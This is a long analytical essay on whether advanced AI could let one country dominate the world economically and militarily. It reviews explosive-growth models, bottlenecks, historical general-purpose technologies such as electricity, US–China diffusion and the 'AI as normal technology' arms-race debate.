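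The yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already reorganised around growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains that the present American economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, to switch at once. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. This delay matters in a contest between countries because a leader might spend most of a three-year head start building the machine tools it needs before rapid growth can begin.

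Forethought's researchers expect the process to speed up later. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* At first AI would direct human workers, then robots and factories would reproduce themselves, and eventually machines would build products atom by atom. They discuss the possibility of the economy doubling every week. That is much more speculative than Binder's estimate, which assumes no new technology beyond AGI and the robots it controls. Davidson estimates that the economy would double about once a year just after AGI.

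### Bottleneck tasks

These results assume that machines do nearly everything. If machines do only some tasks, the remaining tasks may hold back the whole economy. The dispute over explosive growth is largely about how strong this effect would be.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, models this intermediate stage as a feedback loop. Investment funds computing power and research into better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI perform more tasks as "digital workers," which raises output, and part of the extra output funds further investment. During automation, world growth in the model rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3 percent. Potlogea and Ho report that growth may exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them.

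GATE's assumptions favour rapid growth. In the model, every task eventually becomes automatable with enough computing power, AI can replace physical labour without robots, and a single planner makes the world's investment decisions. With the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the total commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho don't believe that figure, or the model's prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027. They added investor uncertainty, imperfect incentives for research and workers who cannot change tasks to the model. With these changes, growth was 12 percent at 40 percent automation and still became explosive around full automation.

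Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a much slower path from a similar starting point. They call the remaining human tasks "weak links", because a shortage of one limits the value of having more of the others. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

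(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for a lack of another. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. On that assumption, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which in the same formula gives a rise of 87 percent. A modest change in one uncertain number therefore makes a large difference.

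Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by querying ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". The slower simulation also looks too cautious for cognitive work at the end of 2026, when researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, as Binder notes. However, faster coding does not help with tasks that AI still cannot do.

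Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of labour. The formula above gives only a 3.6-fold rise in that case at σ = 0.3, largely because it holds the output of the remaining task fixed. Retraining would take time, but over several years Binder's assumption seems closer to what would happen in manufacturing. Binder's second reply is to measure physical output instead of GDP. Childcare and legal advice may remain expensive and hold down GDP while the number of drones and power stations multiplies. A military rival would probably worry more about the number of drones than about GDP.

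Weak links can also make an economy easier to attack, so the harm from advanced AI may arrive before the growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that someone could use an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system long before the same AI had transformed the economy.

Most people who have made forecasts expect growth to be far from explosive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year among economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the public alike. The table applies several growth estimates to the country with 26 percent of world output. It assumes that this country grows at the stated rate, starting immediately, while all others grow at 3 percent.

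| Estimate | Growth per year | Years to pass the rest combined |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | 2.5% | Never |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues to 2075 | 2.5% | Never |
| Potlogea and Ho, 40% of tasks automated, added frictions | 12% | 12.5 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario for 2030 | 15% | 9.5 |
| Potlogea and Ho, 30% of tasks automated, default settings | 20% | 6.8 |
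| Binder, half of output reinvested | 52% | 2.7 |
| Binder, maximum reinvestment | 100% | 1.6 |

Binder's rows refer to physical output after the economy has reorganised, so the actual wait would be several years longer.

### Energy, materials and slow adoption

A shortage of minerals probably would not stop an industrial explosion, at least at first. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much costlier ore would have little effect on the total. Trammell and Korinek estimate that all natural resources together account for less than 5 percent of the economy. If capital accounted for all the rest, its share of output, α, would be 0.95. In a version of their model where technology improves by 1 percent a year, output would then grow by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when α is a third. A resource with no good substitute would eventually slow growth, but only after a long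 period of acceleration.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the worst bottleneck with current technology, because power stations need so much capital relative to their output. In Binder's account of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust recoverable oil, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

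Chips may be a bottleneck too. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argues that the chip industry may be too complex to expand quickly, however much is spent. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times, but concedes that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader sector in the data.

Slow adoption is the traditional reason for doubting that a new technology will transform an economy quickly. Binder thinks it could only delay the explosion, and that a few more years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a good reply to someone who denies that the explosion will ever happen, but a much weaker argument that the inventor will win. In the opening example, three years was enough to decide whether the leader got most of world output or 41 percent.

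A country with the second-best AI but more factories, more generating capacity and faster permits might therefore grow first. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. China is the obvious candidate. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data but expects automation to produce somewhat faster growth there than in the United States, because the Chinese economy uses more labour.

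### Trade and imitation

Explosive growth in one country might spread to others. Forethought's argument that the country could instead keep the growth to itself starts from the possibility that larger economies grow faster. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, and one country has twice its rival's output. If the leader starts at 10 percent a year and the rival at 5 percent, the leader's economy will be three times as large as the rival's after five years and eleven times as large after nine. The formula gives infinite output after ten years, so it can hold only for a while, but that may be long enough to turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one.

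Trade weakens this argument. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and the rest of the world traded freely, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and would pull ahead. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might get there on its own, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A literal eightfold increase from 25 percent would exceed 100 percent, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be 73 percent, close to Davidson's figure.

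A bloc of that size could refuse to trade on terms that helped its rivals, though this would be expensive. No country makes advanced chips alone, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts everyone's output by two-thirds. If the economy were doubling every year or faster, the leader might accept even that loss, or it could separate from its rivals gradually.

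Davidson takes imitation more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of the results. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

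Commerce would spread the technology even without spies. AGI would supply cheap thinking, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies and risk losing the customers to Chinese competitors.

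A reader replying to the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know the important secrets. That might protect a laboratory's methods, but it would not hide the design of a robot sold abroad. A country that exported nothing would give up much of the growth that was supposed to make it dominant.

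A bloc might also hesitate because its members could later use the same method against each other. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led alliance that tightens its restrictions on authoritarian states. It might also come from a small group that had seized power and could order obedient AI systems to block trade.

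A country might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by claiming most of the solar system while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so the country could keep its advantage even after its rivals caught up in technology. This possibility is too remote to guide present policy.

### From output to power

Automated factories would remove some of the delays between a laboratory discovery and a fielded weapon. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and that the weapons would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. In the earlier model of military modernisation, an industrial explosion would raise r, the pace at which the leader puts new equipment into service.

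CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, is more cautious about the conversion of AGI into power. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and identifies five mechanisms through which it could affect the rivalry between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
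- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from these changes

A country could also lose power through some of these mechanisms. A government that automated its industry but faced mass unrest or lost control of its AI systems might end up weaker than before.

Stokes warns that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The state would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means, which would sometimes be unworkable. Stokes calls the analysis informed speculation, but it fits the evidence on bottlenecks, since an AGI that designs a thousand factories adds little to national power until someone builds them and connects them to electricity. CNAS also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, advice that makes sense only if a rival could copy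 the first country's lead.

Even a country with 90 percent of world output would have an economy only nine times the size of all the others combined. The American economy is already more than nine times the size of Russia's, yet Russia can still deter the United States with nuclear weapons. A country that outgrew everyone else could dictate most terms of trade and overwhelm any state without nuclear weapons. To dominate nuclear powers as well, it would have to spend its new wealth on the sensors and interceptors needed to disarm them, and finish building these defenses before its rivals automated their own missile factories.

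## How general-purpose technologies change the balance of power

A new technology can shift power between states without making economies grow by 30 percent a year. Electricity never brought growth that fast, yet by 1945 armed forces depended on it for almost everything they did. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to explain how general-purpose technologies change military strength. It calls this process a "general-purpose military transformation" and says AI will plausibly cause the next one.

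### Broad, indirect and slow

Ding and Dafoe expect the effects to be broad, because a general-purpose technology improves many military tasks. Nuclear fission had large consequences, but it gave armed forces essentially one new thing, the bomb. Armed forces can use computers to draw up a unit's budget, break a cipher or aim a gun, and the effect of computers on military power is the sum of all such uses. People therefore speak of the "computerisation" of an army, but have no similar word for aircraft engines.

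Much of the effect is also indirect. A general-purpose technology makes civilian factories more productive, and a more productive country can build more and better weapons. These effects take a long time because armed forces have to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did.

Finally, Ding and Dafoe expect the largest gains to go to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis. Most uses of the technology are civilian, so most of the engineers, money and improvements are in civilian firms. If the hypothesis is right, a government cannot build a modern army around a few excellent military laboratories.

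### The electrification of war

The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s. Electric motors' share of the horsepower in American manufacturing rose from less than 5 percent in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919, but electrification had its full effect on manufacturing productivity only in the 1920s.

Armed forces took about as long. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network. Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Radar, which relies on the reflection of radio waves that Hertz had discovered, became important only in the Second World War. Officers' resistance caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because captains at sea had been out of reach of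 bureaucrats on land and senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority on board.

Many early forecasters expected electricity to produce a superweapon. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that would bring peace to the world by killing whole armies at the flip of a switch. As late as the 1930s, the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate a rumoured German death ray. Watson-Watt thought it unlikely and preferred to work on detecting objects by radio, the idea behind radar. Forecasters also underestimated electrical technology. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who led much of the effort to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". These mistakes are equally good reasons to distrust confident lists of future AI weapons and confident claims that AI will change little.

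The industrial gains are harder to measure. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when war broke out in 1914, and by 1918 its factories were producing 30,000 a year. American factories built more than 250,000 in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe attribute much of this growth to cheap electricity. It surely helped, but wartime governments were also buying aircraft on a scale that no peacetime customer had. Ding and Dafoe also cite a study in which Ristuccia and Solomou question how much electrification raised productivity.

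### Russia's telephones and submarines

The main evidence for the industrial dependency hypothesis is Russia, which failed to keep pace with Britain even though its armed forces sponsored research, trained scientists, tested new equipment and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. They had some successes. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 the Russians pioneered jamming enemy radio in battle.

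Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans took 100,000 prisoners, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse code machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

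Russia may also have lagged behind Britain in electrical equipment because it was poorer, or because its armed forces were worse at absorbing anything new. To rule out these explanations, Ding and Dafoe examined the submarine, which poverty or a conservative military culture would also have held back, but which did not depend on a broad civilian industry. Submarines entered service in the same period and disrupted naval warfare at least as much as electricity did, but they had very few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched their foreign counterparts. The gap with Britain was much smaller in submarines than in electrical equipment, as the hypothesis predicts.

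This comparison is clever, but it is limited evidence on its own. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that it is hard to generalise from a single case. The submarine is also an imperfect control, because it ran on electric batteries when submerged, and Russia's submarines suffered when the war cut off the supply of German engines.

The hypothesis explains less about rivalries between two advanced countries. German manufacturers adopted electric power about as fast as American ones, yet Britain broke Germany's ciphers and jammed its bombers' signals. A strong electrical industry may have mattered more for whether an army could fight an electronic war at all than for which of two industrial powers fought it better. The United States and China both have large AI industries, so their rivalry may be more like Britain's with Germany than Britain's with Russia.

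### Whether followers catch up

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, expects general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. In a 2019 article that Ding and Dafoe discuss, he argues that countries that are behind should get these technologies quickly, because private firms dominate them and fixed costs are low. He contrasts them with prestige technologies such as space programmes, which have high fixed costs and are dominated by governments. Horowitz also expects commercial technologies to spread quickly, and suggested in 2018 that AI could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other countries.

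Ding and Dafoe reply that an army does not electrify just by buying a dynamo. The disagreement is therefore partly about what it means for a technology to spread. Suppose a small state and a great power download the same free AI model on the same day. If the small state uses it for five tasks and the great power uses it for five hundred, the gap in strength may grow even though both run the same software.

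Drezner and Horowitz are probably right about uses that need little reorganisation, such as hacking or guiding a cheap drone. Ding and Dafoe have the better argument about logistics, maintenance and intelligence analysis. Both effects could happen together. Weak states would then become better able to hurt strong ones without coming closer to matching them.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding extended the argument from armies to whole economies in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The usual account, known as leading-sector theory, is that a country rises by dominating the most innovative new industries. Ding argues that the country which spreads a general-purpose technology most widely pulls ahead, even if somebody else invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, review his evidence from three industrial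 revolutions:

- In the first, Britain led because mechanisation spread across many industries. Mechanics' institutes taught night classes, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.
- In the second, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States overtook Britain because so many American industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.
- In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, while computers spread faster and further through the American economy and produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

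Japan is Ding's most useful case because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership that did not happen. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reports that American policymakers in the 1980s deeply feared Japan would overtake the United States.

Ding attributes these outcomes mainly to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A country needs more than a few brilliant inventors because somebody has to adapt the new technology to thousands of different workplaces. Engineers were trained through night lectures in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the third. Ding also tests the idea statistically by comparing software engineering education with computerisation across a larger group of countries.

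Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, object that Ding recognises good institutions by their results. If training counts as effective only because the technology spread, it can't explain that spread. Ding concedes that the book does not specify which arrangements work, and suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster to new demands for skills. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he also says the book tries to explain only how technology would have contributed to Britain's rise if technology was the main cause, not the whole rise.

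David Kang, another reviewer, offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent. These two figures must convert yen into dollars in different ways, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and 85 percent of the income for half the people gives only about 43 percent of the output. On that lower figure, population explains a good deal of Japan's failure, and the case is weaker evidence for Ding's theory.

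### China's diffusion deficit

The book concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, had already told a Senate committee that China suffers from a "diffusion deficit". He separated the invention indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, from those that measure how widely inventions spread. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with America's 26.9. In 2018, American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese firms. The United States also had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29. Ding compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1970s, whose inventions led observers to overrate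 its technology as a whole.

Much of this evidence is now old. In 2023, Ding put Chinese language models years behind the best foreign ones. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's April 2026 testimony to a House committee, put the lag at "several months or more". The United States still leads in adoption per person. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent in China. But China has more working-age users in total, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States.

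Whether the percentages or the totals matter more depends on how one measures power. Kang notes that China, with four times as many people, could match America's total output with a quarter of its output per person. Ding prefers a measure that combines total output with output per person. The political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies the two, and by that method China would need half of America's output per person to match America, since 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. China's total output is about 65 percent of America's and its output per person about 16 percent, so its score would be about a tenth of America's. That seems too low for a country that can manufacture on China's scale.

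Manufacturing is also the biggest problem for Ding's conclusion. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* counts roughly 105 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, add that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is among the first to build "dark factories", where machines run day and night without workers. Ding and Dafoe say that armed forces need a strong industrial base in the new technology. The United States has the advantage if that base means software engineers and cloud computing, but China has it if the base means factories that can build AI-powered machines.

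### AI that supplies its own engineers

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s and calculate that, if it followed electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. Unlike electricity, AI can write the software that adapts it to a particular warehouse and teach the staff to use it, so it might remove the shortage of skills that held back earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion in this way, by replacing workers. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that the wait for productivity gains has shortened over time. If AI took half as long as electricity, its gestation period could end in the early 2030s.

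The objection casts serious doubt on the date, but less on the rest of the theory. Artificial engineers might well have helped Russia in 1914, but they would have done little for the US Navy, which could get radios but had captains who didn't want them. Firms face similar resistance, and new factories and power lines take time to build no matter who designs them.

Faster adoption would also change which countries benefit. If AI can do the work of engineers, the country with the most computing power can get the most engineering done, and broad technical education becomes less of an advantage. This would favour the United States. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, estimates in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. But a poor country with a free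 model and a modest data centre would also gain some of the expertise that Russia lacked, a levelling effect much like the one Drezner expected.

Inventing AGI first would matter more if adoption were faster. A seven-month lead is about 1.5 percent of a 40-year transition, but 29 percent of a two-year one. The more AI speeds up its own adoption, the more reason a government has to worry about short leads, even if it sees AI as a general-purpose technology.

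### Several races at once

If invention, adoption and production all contribute to power, one country can lead in some and trail in others. Kahl and Mitre list five races between the United States and China. The two countries compete to invent the best AI, to bring it into their military and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the technology stack the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both should try to avoid. In *Foreign Affairs*, Kahl predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms lead in cheaper models and in putting AI into machines.

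| Contest | American strengths | Chinese strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | A lead of several months or more (Chan) | Efficient models that need fewer chips (Chan) |
| Computing power and energy | About 70 percent of AI computing power (Foreign Affairs) | Over 540 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2025 (Chan) |
| Everyday use | 26.3 percent of working-age people (CSIS) | More than twice as many users in total (CSIS) |
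| Physical machines | Leading driverless cars and robotics models (Chan) | Most industrial robots installed (Kahl and Mitre) |
| Foreign markets | Much higher revenue from models (Chan) | More downloads of free models (Chan) |

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that Beijing is not trying to win a race to AGI. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they expect a great deal from AI but want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, adds that AGI's arrival will not bring a sudden change, and that power comes from the technology's diffusion.

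China's priorities are partly a response to scarcity, as Chan acknowledges. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government that can't afford the biggest models has good reason to emphasise other things, and its priorities might change if it had more chips. China's lead in physical AI is also at an early stage. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, which is very few compared with 105 million manufacturing workers.

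The idea of separate races also depends on a lead in one not carrying over to the others. That has been roughly true so far, but it would change if the best models could design better robots, run the factories that build them and train the people who use them. A gradual advance could still let the leader in models catch up in the other races, even if Edelman is right that nobody will notice a single moment when AGI arrives.

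### Policies for diffusion

Ding recommends that the United States train many more people to work with AI, partly through community colleges, and set up technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt it. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, to give politicians a more balanced picture of China's abilities. In the roundtable he warns against excluding Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers, and criticises the fixation on stopping inventions from leaking to China. Ding and Dafoe consider links to a wide base of AI engineers more important for the armed forces than access to star researchers.

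Kahl and Mitre want tax credits and grants for AI and robots in manufacturing, logistics and energy, and retraining for displaced workers. They would have AI companies and security agencies develop applications together, and would finance digital infrastructure in developing countries that might otherwise buy Chinese systems. Unlike Ding, they also heavily emphasize protecting the American lead. Chan's priorities are faster permits for power stations and grid connections, incentives for American companies to release open models, and computing power for universities. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, similarly recommends building more power generation, reviving manufacturing and working out how companies and workers can use AI.

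Drezner doubts that politicians will invest in these policies, because the gains may take decades to appear. Ding admits that the benefits go to many scattered groups, while a subsidy for one industry has obvious winners. If AI shortens the delay, the gains could arrive within a politician's career, but some of the policies would lose value. For example, a four-year course could train people for engineering jobs that AI has taken over by the time they graduate. Power lines would be useful on either timetable, as would advisers who help small manufacturers reorganise production.

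## The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as an arms race. They reason that a lead of a few months gives little advantage if a technology takes decades to change an economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects in the long run. They deny that AI will behave like a separate species, and they oppose policies that assume it will, such as limits on who may build powerful models.

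### Methods, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods, products and adoption. Methods are the models and the techniques for training them. Products are the applications that companies build on the models, such as coding assistants. Adoption happens when people and organisations start using the products and change their habits, jobs and rules to fit them.

Methods improve fastest, though their progress may slow because computing power is expensive and researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect benefits and harms to come mainly from deployment.

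AI products take longer to develop where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within a few hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Companies also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI product may have to learn each workplace separately.

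Adoption is slower still, especially where lives are at stake. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

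Even where adoption looks fast, people may not use the technology much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing that gain by the share of hours assisted implies that people were about 25 percent more productive when they used AI. At that rate, using it in every working hour would give a one-time increase in output of about 25 percent. The gain per hour is very probably larger now, so these figures are not an upper limit.

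Narayanan gave newer reasons to expect delay in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk he published in the pair's newsletter. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A company can hand over 70 out of 100 tasks to an AI agent that always succeeds at those 70, but it has to check all the work of an agent that fails at random 30 percent of the time.

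Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and maintaining it. Instantaneous coding would therefore make engineers at most 1.5 times as productive, by the same arithmetic that limits how much AI can speed up weapons development. The limit would rise if AI took over the rest of the job too, but he sees those parts growing. He expects companies to spend decades reorganising work around AI, and thinks they have barely started, even in software.

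### Capability and power

The essay also distinguishes capability, which is how well a system performs the tasks people set it, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on the accounts, money, machines and authority people let the system use. A model may be able to write perfect banking software without having permission to move any money.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they would limit the access that AI systems receive. Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and a rule that each program gets only the access its task requires. Many people who worry about superintelligence concentrate instead on giving AI the right aims, because they assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever its owners do. Narayanan and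 Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk.

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor applied similar reasoning to states in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. A government that owns the best model has a capability, but it gains power only as its firms and agencies put the model to use. A Manhattan Project for AGI would have no explosion to show that it had succeeded, and a better model would not remove the obstacles to using one. Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they think this gap matters much less than how well each country uses AI, a point they take from Ding.

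However, competition affects how much access people give an AI system. A company or army that keeps people in charge of every large decision may lose to one that doesn't. Limited access is therefore a reliable safeguard only if there is no arms race or if governments can restrain it.

### Why nuclear power had no arms race

Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as a contest in which rivals deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, so that reckless competitors beat careful ones. They expect this in some industries and think ordinary regulation can stop it. American steamboat companies and meatpackers once neglected safety because much of the harm fell on other people, and such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

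In driverless cars, safety and commercial success have gone together. Waymo, which has a strong safety culture, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These few companies are too small a sample to show that safety usually helps a business succeed, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

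"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a government has little reason to relax its safety rules just because a rival does, since unsafe AI in its hospitals or on its roads would mostly harm its own people. The paper compares this to nuclear power. The superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations. People near the reactors bore the risk, and in many countries the public backlash badly set the industry back.

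A simple inequality shows what this comparison assumes. A government gains by dropping a safety rule if

B + R > s × C

B is the domestic benefit of faster adoption, R is the value of getting ahead of a rival, C is the expected cost of the extra accidents, and s is the share of that cost that falls at home. A government gains from dropping a safety rule when B + R is greater than sC. For nuclear power, R was small and s was high, though less than 1, since fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. If B is 40, C is 100 and s is 0.9, the government keeps the rule as long as R is below 50. If it believes AI will decide the next war, R could be far higher, and it would drop the rule even though nearly all the victims would be its own citizens.

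Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from the comparison because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They also leave out cyberattacks on foreign countries, which they treat as misuse. They admit that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry could win abroad, but in 2025 they saw no sign of a careless rush to adopt AI.

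In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the writer Scott Alexander objects to the military exclusion. He argues that military competition is central to arms races, and that in the United States it can't be separated from the civilian industry. The Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. A government whose armed forces depend on these companies may hesitate to regulate them.

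This objection seems right. The comparison with nuclear power is a good reason to doubt that countries will race to put unsafe AI into hospitals, but it is weak evidence about the contest that supporters of the superweapon framing fear. It also applies better to deployment than to development. In the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that rapid AGI development is driving developers to cut corners, which could be true even if no hospital or airline were rushing to deploy AI.

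The two sides also disagree about whether rivalry with China has weakened regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American state legislatures considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Alexander suspects that the count includes any bill that mentions AI, such as an education budget with a small sum for AI lessons. When he wrote, no bill aimed at catastrophic misalignment had become law.

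### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for building models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits can't last because too many people already know how to build capable models. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and any large state can afford the computing. Hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work mostly for private companies, so governments can't keep secrets as they might in their own laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite DeepSeek's rapid progress as an example of how quickly capabilities spread.

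This argument is strong when applied to keeping secrets for years, but weaker over a few months, since a laboratory can still protect one model's weights or one new training method for that long. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises the related concern that the nuclear analogy leads people to expect too much control over the spread of models.

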